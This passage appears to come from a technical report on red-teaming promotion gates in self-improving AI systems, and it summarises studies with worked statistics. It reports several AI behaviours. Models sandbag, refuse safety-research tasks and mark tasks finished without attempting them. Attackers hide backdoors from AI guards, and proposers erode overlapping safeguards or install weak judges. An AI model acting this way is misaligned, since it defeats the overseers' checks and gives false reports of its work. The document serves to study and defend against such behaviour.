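The first three rows of the table use her illustrative figures, which don't come from any real red team. The last row shows what happens when the two rates are equal.

| q1 | q0 | Campaigns, all failed | Evidence | Odds of a weak gate fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 | 15.85 bits | 59,049 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
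| 0.90 | 0.90 | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

If a red team beats weak gates 90% of the time and acceptable gates 85% of the time, its failures are only weak evidence about which kind of gate it faced. Five failed campaigns by this team provide less evidence than one failed campaign by a team that beats weak gates just as often but acceptable gates only 10% of the time. An attack success rate measured only on weak gates can't distinguish the two teams, because it measures q1 but not q0.

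The 3.17 bits from one clean campaign rely on outside knowledge of how this red team does against weak and acceptable gates. Without that knowledge, the same result gives only an upper bound of 95% on the campaign success rate. With it, three clean campaigns reduce the odds of a weak gate by a factor of 729. That exceeds the hundredfold standard, which takes 915 trials to meet when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is half that.

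The red team's win rates against weak gates (q1) and acceptable gates (q0) have to be estimated. Suppose it wins nine of ten campaigns against a weak gate and one of ten against an acceptable gate. The 95% lower bound on q1 is then 0.61, and the 95% upper bound on q0 is 0.39. At those bounds, a clean campaign provides only 0.62 bits of evidence, a fifth of the amount calculated from the observed rates. Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q0 when q0 is unknown, since this can only understate the evidence.

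Kaur considers q0 the harder rate to estimate, because it requires a reference that really is acceptable. For a gate, we can bound q0 without one. If the owner defines an acceptable gate as one with a worst-case rate of at most 10% per campaign, then by the inequality above, q0 is at most 10% for every red team within the budget. We can't bound q1 this way, because a gate may have a flaw that the best attacker would exploit every time but this red team would never find.

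A positive control therefore measures q1 only for gates with similar weaknesses. An evaluator can build several controls by switching off one of the real gate's checks at a time, or use an older version with gaps that engineers have since repaired, such as Philipp's process tools. The controls shouldn't be too easy to beat, because a gate that promotes everything gives any attacker a q1 of 1, and a single failed campaign then counts as infinite evidence under the formula. The red team also shouldn't know which gate is the control, because trying harder there would make its failures against the real gate look more meaningful than they are.

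### Too little skill, time or knowledge

A red team may lack skill, time or knowledge of the gate. Each of these shortfalls lowers the measured promotion rate, so they don't tend to cancel out the way random errors do. A team that is both unskilled and rushed will usually underestimate the worst case by more than a team with only one of these problems.

Whether a red team has enough time and knowledge depends on how much of each the claim assumes the proposer has. One day per goal is enough if the claim is about a proposer with the same limit, but if the real proposer runs for months, the measured rate is probably too low. An outside red team that has never seen the gate's code is a poor substitute for an AI proposer that reads it every day.

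To check whether the red team had too little time, an evaluator can plot the number of goals achieved against the hours spent. If three of the four successes in the invented test came in the last hour of the day allowed for each goal, a longer test would probably have found more. A curve that flattens early is less informative, because the team may have exhausted the gate's weaknesses or only its own ideas. To check whether the team knew too little, a second team can attack the same goals with access to the source code. To check whether it lacked skill, the evaluator can repeat some goals with a stronger model or better tools. If any of these changes clearly raises the rate, the original figure was too low for an attacker with the extra resource. Even if none does, a still better attacker could succeed.

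### Refusal by the attacking model

An AI attacker may decline to attack, as happened in Philipp's first attempt. Models also refuse requests that don't sound criminal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2025 simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Some tasks involved safety research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused these tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 refused far less often. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to help the researchers format text describing their test scenarios.

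Some refusals would be easy to miss. When working without a user, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often called the tool that marks a task as finished without having attempted the task. A script that counts finished tasks would record each of these refusals as an attack that the gate had stopped.

Suppose the attacker in the invented test had refused 20 of the 60 goals and succeeded on four of the other 40. The evaluator could report any of three rates:

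- 4/60 = 6.7%, if refusals count as failures
- 4/40 = 10%, if the evaluator leaves them out
- 24/60 = 40%, if they count as successes.

A hostile proposer wouldn't refuse, so the 6.7% is too low if an equally skilled attacker would have achieved any of the 20 refused goals. The 10% applies to all 60 goals only if the refused ones were about as difficult as the rest. That is doubtful, because models probably refuse the most obviously harmful goals most often, and the gate may be unusually good or bad at stopping those. The evaluator should report the number of refusals with the rate, and retry the refused goals with another model or a human attacker.

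### Attackers that hide their ability

A model may also appear to attack while deliberately doing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Like refusal, this lowers the measured acceptance rate, but it leaves no obvious trace. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, mention that training a model not to refuse openly may lead it to underperform in hidden ways.

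Taylor and colleagues tested how well investigators can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five language models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the input contained a secret password. Without it, Cedar performed like a weaker model on many kinds of task, and Oak did so only on hacking exercises that involved software tools. The other three models did not sandbag. Two of these had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to attract false suspicion. The third was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger.

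A second team, which didn't know how the models were made, tried to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, including the padded one, whose ordinary mistakes looked suspicious in a model of its apparent size. It concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it judged two of the five correctly.

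Training was much better at recovering hidden ability than at proving that a model had been hiding it. After training on a single correct example of a task, Cedar performed at least as well as it did with its password. The investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised the score by only 13, so some of the gain was probably real learning. The same kind of training raised one honest model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, and the investigators continued to suspect that model of hiding ability.

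The game had one team of investigators and ten models, including those from an earlier practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that it may be easier to elicit the hidden ability of a password-locked model than that of a model that underperforms to pursue its own goals.

Simpler tests don't seem to be reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to two ordinary Llama models. The larger gave false positives on three questions and the smaller on six. Another test, from neuropsychology, uses multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows nothing should score at chance level, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform, and found that they favoured certain answer positions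 instead of avoiding the right answers. In the related *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers. The below-chance test also doesn't transfer to a gate, because we don't know how often a malicious proposal would succeed by guessing.

Training the model on an example, such as a malicious proposal that beat a weak gate, is more promising for red teams. The evaluator wants the strongest attacker available, so an improvement is welcome whether or not the model had been hiding its ability. But as Barnett and Thiergart point out, nobody can train a model on attacks that nobody has found.

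Models may be less able to underperform when they write code. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models stated in their reasoning that they intended to underperform and then produced correct code. But a malicious change can work and still be easy to spot. If an attacker holds back by writing broken changes, the evaluator will see many of them fail the outcome check. An attacker can also hold back by concealing working changes badly. These will pass the outcome check and the gate will reject them, which will make the gate look strong.

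Souly and colleagues searched for a related behaviour, deliberate sabotage of safety research, and found none in the four models. An automatic grader flagged a few cases, but researchers reviewed a sample by hand and judged every one a false alarm. Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage work only when it is confident nobody will catch it. The same caveat applies to any search for an attacker that is holding back.

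### The gap between attacker and target

A red team that tries its hardest can still be weaker than the proposers it represents. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters for jailbreaks in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They set AI attackers against AI targets in more than 600 pairings, using four attack methods and 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They first removed the attacking models' tendency to refuse, so that refusal wouldn't be mistaken for weakness. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

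Attackers with higher exam scores succeeded more often, with a rank correlation above 0.84. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Their median fit across targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

The predictions below follow from this fit.

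| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 50% | +1 | 72% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 50% | 73% | −1 | 7% |
| 50% | 88% | −2 | 1.4% |

The same attacker's success rate falls from 31% to 1.4% as the targets improve. The fit leaves out four early Llama models, which resisted attack much better than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues think the models' safety training explains this, so a target's robustness doesn't depend on general ability alone.

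### Does the trend apply to gates?

A gate made only of test suites and score thresholds has no exam score, and an attacker can't persuade it. This difference may matter because the attackers' success correlated most closely with their social-science scores. Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion. If so, the trend is more likely to hold for a gate in which an AI reviewer reads each change and the proposer's explanation of it.

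Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) provide evidence closer to gates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. In one of their experiments, an AI attacker adds a backdoor to a short Python program and an AI guard inspects the result. The attacker wins only if the changed program still passes its original tests, gives a wrong output on an input that the attacker has chosen, and doesn't arouse the guard's suspicion. More capable models did better in both roles, but attackers gained more from extra ability than guards. From curves fitted to the results, Engels and colleagues calculate that even with the best possible chain of intermediate overseers, oversight would succeed only 10.0% of the time against a system 400 points above the overseers on a chess-style rating scale.

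However, the stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among backdoors that did work, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get past the guard. Let v be the share of an attacker's changes that really do the harm, and s the share of those that the gate promotes. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is

v·s.

An outcome check removes the changes that don't work, so a promotion rate per valid proposal measures s. In the Python experiment, v rose with ability and s didn't. If the same were true of a promotion gate, a stronger proposer would achieve more of its goals without changing the rate per valid proposal. With s at 2%, raising v from 20% to 80% would raise the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts from 2.0% to 7.7%.

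Assuming that s stays constant for the proposers of late 2026 would be unwise, because the study used short programs and much older models, such as GPT-4o. Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors were obvious to humans and that real attacks can span several files. A large codebase gives a more capable model more room to hide a change, so better concealment may show up only in harder tests.

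If the jailbreak slope applied to a gate, each unit of δ would multiply the odds of success by e^1.73, or about 5.6. A promotion rate of 2% for today's red team would become 10% for a proposer one unit stronger and 39% for a proposer two units stronger. The true slope for a gate could be much flatter or steeper. An evaluator can estimate it by running attackers of several strengths against the same frozen gate, but projecting the result to a proposer stronger than all of them assumes that the trend continues.

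The gap can also mislead an owner who tests every new version of a gate with the same red team. Suppose each version uses a newer AI model as its reviewer, and the promotion rate falls from 7% to 1%. The gate has become harder for that red team to beat, but the proposer may have received the same upgrade as the reviewer. The owner needs a red team that improves at least as fast as the proposer, and should also run the old red team to show how much of any change comes from the gate.

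### Giving the red team advantages

An evaluator can partly make up for not having the best possible attacker by giving the red team advantages that a real proposer lacks. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of whether criminals could misuse an AI model work only if the evaluators outdo the attackers they stand in for. They add that it is easier to justify assuming this when the evaluators have, for example, a version of the model without safety training, or the means to train it for the task. For a promotion gate, the advantages could include the source code, the hidden test data, a report of which check rejected each proposal, or a newer model than the proposer's.

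Write B⁺ for the budget with these advantages added. A larger budget can't lower the worst-case rate, so

p_max(G, B) ≤ p_max(G, B⁺).

This doesn't show that the red team's own rate under B⁺ is above the worst-case rate for a real proposer. That requires a further assumption,

p(G, R, B⁺) ≥ p_max(G, B),

which means that the advantages are worth at least as much as the skill the red team lacks. The evaluator has to argue for this, and one experiment can help. An older model attacks the gate with the source code, and a newer model attacks it without. If the older model succeeds at least as often, over enough goals to rule out chance, then on this gate the code is worth at least the difference in skill between those two models. It may be worth less than the difference between the red team and the best proposer.

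Any advantages given to the red team also have to address its particular weakness. Source code is of little use to an attacker that can't find flaws by reading it, and extra time doesn't help if the model refuses the task.

If a red team gets extra help and still fails, that is better evidence that the gate is sound. Its successes are weaker evidence of a flaw, because they may depend on the help. An evaluator with enough resources should therefore run the test both with and without the help.

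An owner may object that giving the red team the source code makes the results too pessimistic to use. Suppose the red team succeeds on four of 60 goals without the code and on 15 of 60 with it. An owner who acts on the second rate, 25%, might reject a gate that is adequate against proposers who can't see the code, or make the gate so strict that it blocks most useful changes.

The 25% rate comes from a red team that had the gate's code, so it isn't a forecast for the present proposer, who doesn't have it. The increase from 6.7% to 25% suggests how much the gate's protection depends on keeping the code secret. It also gives the owner a margin for attackers who are better than the red team or who learn more than they should. If the code leaks, the owner can use the 25% as an estimate. If the red team had achieved none of the 60 goals even with the code, the bound of 4.9% would apply to a team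 that knew more than the proposer does. That would be a stronger result than the same bound from a team without the code, though still not an upper bound on the worst-case rate.

Readers can interpret the result only if the evaluator states the red team's advantages. Given only "25%", they can't tell whether the figure includes a safety margin from those advantages or measures how often the gate fails in normal use. The margin can also disappear. Barnett and Thiergart note that outsiders who steal a model have much the same means as the evaluators. In a self-improving system, the margin can disappear without theft, because a red team that uses a newer model than the proposer loses that advantage as soon as the proposer receives the same model.

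## When the gate decides many times in a row

A proposer in a self-improving system can keep submitting changes for as long as the system runs, so the system's owner needs to know what the gate lets through over a whole run as well as in a single decision. The two can differ greatly because a rejected attacker can try again, and because changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together.

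### How a small rate grows

By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a gate with a promotion rate p of 4% has a 56% chance of accepting at least one of 20 resubmissions. The attacker's chance of success reaches 50% by the 17th.

| Submissions | p = 4% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 56% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

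An owner who wants at most a 5% chance that any of 20 malicious submissions is promoted needs an acceptance rate of at most 0.26% per submission. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 1,169 independent trials with no acceptances, compared with 59 for the same 5% limit on a single submission.

These figures assume that the verdicts are independent. If every submission has a 4% chance of promotion but the verdicts can be correlated, the chance of at least one promotion in 20 submissions can be anywhere from 4%, when all 20 verdicts always agree, to 80%, when at most one of the 20 is ever promoted. Verdicts on the same attack tend to agree, and attack goals differ in difficulty, so the true figure is usually below the 56% that independence gives.

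An attacker who learns from rejections raises this figure, because the acceptance rate climbs above 4%. If each rejection raised the next attempt's chance by one percentage point, the chance of at least one acceptance within 20 attempts would be 95%.

Many gates also reuse the same test tasks for every decision. This can make undeserved acceptances more likely, because a proposer may gradually learn what scores well on those tasks. It can also make them less likely, because a version accepted partly by luck has an inflated score that the next lucky change must beat. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found signs of this second effect when AI models rewrote their own instructions and a gate kept the rewrites that scored higher. With 16 reused tasks, changes accepted after an earlier acceptance had their gains overstated by an average of 5.2 percentage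 points, compared with the 9.7 predicted by a model that assumes fresh tasks. Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause, and their proposers were not trying to exploit the tasks.

### PACE, a gate that guards against luck

One response to repeated decisions is to require stronger evidence for each. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a gate that does this with a sequential test, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The gate runs the current and proposed versions on the same tasks and ignores every task on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the new version in each remaining task, so the stake grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when it loses. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

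If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, so the expected stake never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate checks it. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models solving school mathematics problems, with another model editing their instructions. The gates judged edits on 40 problems, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted edit had helped. In one experiment, the starting instructions contained a deliberately bad line, so removing it was a large, real improvement. A greedy gate accepted three or more changes per run on average. Between 30% and 42% of them brought no gain on the separate problems, and 10% to 33% made the agent worse.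 PACE accepted the real improvement and nothing else in every run.

In a second experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the agents' answers varied at random. The greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful. PACE accepted fewer than one per run on average. Both experiments are small, with three to five runs per setting. The percentages are shares of accepted changes, not proposed ones, so they aren't comparable with a promotion rate.

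The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Over 20 useless candidates, PACE could accept one on average and still stay within its guarantee. Hu and Tang point out that even the single-decision limit fails when the system picks the best of several candidates before the test or reuses tasks from one round to the next. If four useless candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 19% of the time.

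More importantly for a red team, PACE tests whether a change improves the score, not what the change is for. Under the test's assumptions, a malicious change that doesn't affect the score has at most a 5% chance of being accepted per submission. If a malicious change really improves the score, accepting it isn't an error by PACE's definition, and more test tasks make acceptance more likely. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the gate can't certify improvements that its test tasks don't show. For the same reason, it can't reject a change for harm that those tasks don't show.

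### How overlapping safeguards hide each loss

A sequence of changes can remove a system's protection even if no single change causes visible harm. A study by So and colleagues examined this in 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, each generation proposed to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, an AI model rewrote the instructions freely.

AppWorld simulates apps in which an agent could misuse another user's login, and four written rules were meant to prevent this. The experimenters measured misuse under all 16 combinations of these rules. The table gives the share of risky tasks that ended in misuse for the main model and a weaker one.

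| Rules in place | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Only: label each saved login with its owner | 0% | 13% |
| Only: use a saved login if it matches the user's own | 1% | 60% |
| Only: never act on another person's account | 17% | 47% |
| Only: check the account after logging in | 42% | 40% |
| None | 69% | 60% |

So and colleagues call a set of rules protected if the misuse rate is at most 5%. They define its margin as

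m(T) = the smallest number of rules whose deletion from the set T leaves it unprotected.

For DeepSeek, either the owner labels or the matching rule is enough on its own to protect the system. Protection fails only if both are deleted, so the full set has a margin of 2. Deleting only one is "masked", meaning the system stays protected but its margin falls to 1.

The usual checks rarely catch a masked deletion, meaning one that leaves the system protected. Masked deletions caused new misuse in only 1.6% of risky tasks, compared with 42.2% for deletions that removed protection. A batch of 40 tasks held about four risky ones, so an audit of the whole batch would detect a typical masked deletion about 6% of the time (1 − 0.984⁴). Gates that used only task success accepted 32 masked deletions, and the batches for those decisions contained 114 risky tasks and no new misuse.

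The same problem affects how a red team selects its proposals. If an outcome check requires the system to be safe before a change and unsafe after it, the evaluator would discard a masked deletion as harmless, even though two such deletions in a row can remove all effective protection.

The greedy gate accepted 48% of deletions and lost protection in five of six loops within eight generations. Four of those five loops had no rules left. The paired gate accepted 4% of deletions and lost protection in none of its six loops. With only six loops, its failure rate could still be as high as 39% per loop at 95% confidence, so the experiment shows that the paired gate is much better here but not that it is safe.

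A longer run would probably expose it. So and colleagues combined their estimated acceptance rates in a simulation, which gave the paired gate a 0.3% chance of losing protection by generation 8, 19% by generation 64 and 77% by generation 200. Going from 8 to 64 generations, an eightfold increase, raised the risk about 64-fold. This is expected when two particular deletions are needed, because the chance of two rare events both happening grows roughly with the square of the number of opportunities. Extrapolating in a straight line from a short, clean test would badly underestimate the risk. The simulation assumes a fixed pool of tasks and constant acceptance rates.

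### When deleting a safeguard raises the score

The paired gate did much worse in OpsSim, the simulated operations service, when a tight step limit made it harder to complete tasks while following the rules. Across both environments, the paired gate accepted 9 of the 292 deletions whose expected effect on success was too small to be significant, and 46 of the 92 with a larger expected effect. With a limit of three steps per task, it lost protection in four of six loops with DeepSeek and in all six with GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model.

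The paired gate's acceptance rule explains why larger test batches can make this worse. It needs at least five tasks that only the new version solves, and more if there are any that only the old version solves. (Five wins and no losses would occur by chance 3.1% of the time, and four wins and no losses 6.3%, which is above the 5% limit.) Suppose that deleting a safeguard lets the agent solve an extra 10% of tasks and never causes it to fail one. The number of extra tasks solved then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of at least five is:

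| Tasks per batch | Expected extra tasks solved | Chance that the paired gate accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 4 | 37% |
| 120 | 12 | 99% |

So and colleagues predicted the effect in a simulation before running the loops. They predicted that half the loops would lose protection when the safeguard lowered task success by 20 percentage points with batches of 20 tasks, 9 points with 40 tasks and 3 points with 120. In the experiment, five of the six loops with 120-task batches lost protection when the safeguard lowered task success by 3 points, while none of the 40-task loops did. However, the 120 tasks were repeated draws from a pool of 60, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 acceptances in the large-batch loops. The evidence supports the direction of the effect well, but not the exact threshold for 120 tasks.

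A sequential test doesn't solve this problem either. In a separate simulation, So and colleagues replaced the paired test with a betting test of the same general kind as PACE. By generation 200, the risk of losing protection in AppWorld fell from 79% to 12%. In OpsSim with the three-step limit, where the deletions brought real gains, it fell only from 84% to 80%.

### What the stricter test costs

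The paired gate kept its safeguards in AppWorld partly because it accepted so few edits. When So and colleagues gave it an edit that really raised task success by 7.5 percentage points, it accepted the edit in 8% of decisions, while the greedy gate accepted it in 96%. The paired gate accepted a 27.5-point improvement 91% of the time. Relaxing its significance level from 5% to 20% raised acceptance of the smaller improvement to 54%, but also raised acceptance of masked deletions from about 4% to 17%.

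Hu and Tang found a similar drawback over whole runs. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, loops with a paired test on 16 tasks ended behind greedy loops at classifying questions, by 7.4 points for a smaller model and 12.3 for a larger one. None of the stricter rules in the study reliably beat greedy acceptance. The study also didn't reproduce the decline that repeated lucky acceptances can cause. The greedy loops that had seemed most at risk ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which is within the noise. So accepting many useless changes doesn't always make an agent measurably worse at its tasks. But these experiments measured accuracy, and a loop can lose its safeguards while staying accurate.

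### Auditing for harm and for remaining protection

A gate can also check for harm directly. In AppWorld, So and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, with six loops for each. The last column shows how often the final versions misused a login when Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, ran them.

| Gate | Risky tasks used to check for harm | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Misuse with the weaker model |
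|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, with a veto on new harm in the batch | About 4 per batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, with a large harm audit | 120 per version | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, with a test that removes each rule in turn | 30 per rule | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired | None | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The large audit prevented every loss of protection, but five of its six final versions had a margin of only 1. An audit of present behaviour can't detect the loss of a spare safeguard. To detect such a loss, the fourth gate accepts a change only if the new version would stay protected with any one of its rules missing.

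The last column needs some caution. Qwen3-30B could solve only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few owners would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, final versions that were still protected under DeepSeek rarely misused a login, whichever gate had produced them. A low margin still matters to a red team because the margin is the number of further deletions an attacker needs. Versions with margins of 1 and 2 can have the same misuse rate today, but a single accepted deletion would make the first one fail.

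Removing each rule in turn can also reduce performance on ordinary tasks. In OpsSim with the three-step limit, this gate kept all six loops protected, but the final versions solved 35 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks than those of the greedy gate. Making the one vital rule read-only also protected all six loops, with a drop of only 5 points, but somebody has to know in advance which rule is vital.

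### A proposer that plans

A proposer that chose its deletions deliberately could do better than this random one. Suppose the paired gate accepts the deletion of any rule with a probability of 4%. Over eight generations, a random proposer has a 0.7% chance of removing both of the rules that are sufficient alone, because many of its proposals concern the other two rules. A proposer that submits only deletions of the two sufficient rules needs two acceptances in eight attempts, and its chance is 3.8%, about five times as high. This calculation leaves out other strategies an attacker might use, such as choosing changes that also raise the score.

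A proposer can also weaken a rule without deleting it. In the 18 loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues asked a model to make the instructions less work to follow. The model rarely removed a whole rule, but the gates accepted ten edits to the safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. Tested alone, the weakened rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

In three further runs, GEPA, a widely available prompt optimiser, kept the written login rules word for word and changed the text around them. Qwen3-30B misused logins with two of the three final versions, in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the starting version. These numbers are small, and nobody had asked GEPA to weaken anything. But an evaluator who only checked that every rule was still present would have found nothing wrong.

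### Testing whole sequences

A red team can measure accumulated risk directly by attacking a run of decisions and treating the whole run as one trial. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the system and allows a fixed number of submissions, say 20, with every accepted change staying in place for the next. The team applies the outcome check to the system after each acceptance and counts the run as a success for the attacker if the combined changes cause the stated harm, even when no single change does.

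Testing whole runs takes hardly any more gate decisions than testing single submissions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs succeed, the evaluator needs 59 clean runs of 20 decisions each, or 1,180 decisions. Testing single submissions would take 1,169, but that figure assumes the attacker learns nothing between submissions. The extra work is mainly in starting fresh 59 times.

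At the end of each run, the evaluator should also measure how much protection remains by removing each safeguard in turn and repeating the outcome check. With four safeguards and 30 risky tasks for each, this takes 120 more checks. Thirty tasks is a small sample. A test that allows one harmful result in 30 has about an 18% chance of passing a version with a true harm rate of 10%. A report could then state, for example, that no run caused harm but the average margin fell from 2 to 1.2, which would warn the owner that longer runs may cause harm.

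The evidence So and colleagues give for measuring margin comes from two simulated environments, each with four written rules against one kind of harm. In several other settings, strong models avoided the harm without any written rule. An evaluator can also remove sandboxes or permissions one at a time in a test copy, but nobody has shown that these safeguards erode in the same way as written rules.

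### When the gate itself changes

Some self-improving systems replace their judges as they run, so a measured promotion rate can describe a gate that is no longer in use. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to replace its judges in this way. It keeps an archive of versions, each containing agents that do a task, such as writing research papers, and evaluators that judge the results. The evaluators decide which versions the search favours, so they act partly as a gate.

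The search runs in epochs, and a single frozen evaluator scores all the work within each one. At the checkpoint that ends an epoch, the system tests the current evaluator and its potential replacements on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. It ranks them by a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + incorrect) distribution, and installs the highest-ranked one. It then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

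When Iacob and colleagues kept one evaluator throughout, the paper-writing agent adapted to it until the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so they had a good reason not to keep one. An owner who freezes a gate to keep a test result valid faces the same problem, because the proposer may keep adapting to that gate after the test ends.

Replacing the reviewer changes the gate's behaviour, and not always for the better. In one run, the old reviewer accepted 42% of 100 test papers and the new one accepted 32%, while human reviewers had accepted half. Accuracy fell from 84% to 80%, because the system had also rewarded the new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. With only 100 papers, part of each difference may be chance. Replacements also permanently changed how the system ranked its versions. When the experimenters kept the old scores instead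 of erasing them, the ranking hardly changed.

A red-team result should lapse in the same way when its gate changes, although parts of it may be reusable. Suppose the gate in the invented test consists of a deterministic test suite and an AI reviewer. Of the 300 malicious proposals, the test suite rejected 200, the reviewer rejected 94, and six were promoted. If the owner replaces only the reviewer, the test suite's 200 rejections still stand, and the evaluator can rerun the other 100 proposals. This gives the new gate's acceptance rate for the old proposals only, so the red team still has to write new ones.

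Replacing a gate often requires many more trials, because each new gate has to be tested. If an owner replaces a gate every week and wants to show each time that the new gate's promotion rate is below 1%, the 52 tests in a year need 15,548 clean trials. The Red Queen Gödel Machine limits a similar kind of repeated work by doubling the interval between checkpoints, so total rescoring is at most about twice the number of original evaluations.

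Repeated testing also makes lucky results more likely. If an owner tests 20 unacceptable gates, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An owner who keeps whichever of several gates has the lowest measured promotion rate will tend to underestimate that gate's true rate. Hu and Tang measured the same kind of bias in agents. After selection on 16 reused tasks, the final scores were 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate tasks. Scoring the starting and final versions on 64 fresh tasks removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The equivalent for a gate is to attack the chosen version again with new proposals and report only that result.

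The proposer may also influence the replacement evaluator. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the model that edits the agents can also edit the evaluators, and in one coding run 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both agents and evaluators used. The comparison on known examples prevents a bad evaluator from taking over. Iacob and colleagues prove that if every accuracy estimate is within η of the truth, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it displaces. If estimates are within 3 percentage points, for example, the replacement can be up to 6 points less accurate. The guarantee covers accuracy only on those fixed examples, so an evaluator could satisfy it and still fail to detect a kind of harm that none of them contains.

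The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a July 2026 account of the project for general readers, calls the work preliminary. None of the experiments included a proposer trying to install a weak judge. When a system can replace its judge, a red team should try to install a weak one and test the replacement step as a separate promotion gate.

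## What can support a claim about every possible attack

Attacking a gate can only give a lower bound on its worst-case promotion rate. An upper bound requires an argument that covers every change the gate could receive. *Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on making AI-written code do what people meant, contrasts testing, which checks a finite number of inputs, with proof, which covers all possible inputs. But someone first has to write an exact specification of what the program must do, and even with proof, no automatic gate can be right about every change.

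### Why no automatic gate can be right about every change

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program, and a gate as a procedure that compares the current program p with a candidate q and always stops with a verdict. Their proof uses a very simple score:

J(p) = 1 if p, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1; otherwise J(p) = 0.

A candidate is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. The theorem is that no gate is both sound and complete.

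Suppose there were such a gate. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if it rejects q. (Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code.) If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. Both cases contradict the assumption.

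The candidate q behaves badly if and only if the gate accepts it. Moser and colleagues show that the argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and can take at least two values, one better than the other. Scoring harmful programs 0 and harmless ones 1 meets this condition, so no automatic gate can accept every harmless change and reject every harmful one.

The theorem still applies to a gate that decides partly at random, if the gate errs at most a third of the time on any candidate. A computer could work through all the possible random choices and take the more likely verdict, which would give a deterministic gate of the kind the theorem excludes. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop a particular attacker from constructing q, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because the person isn't a computable procedure in this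 model, but this doesn't show that human reviewers are reliable.

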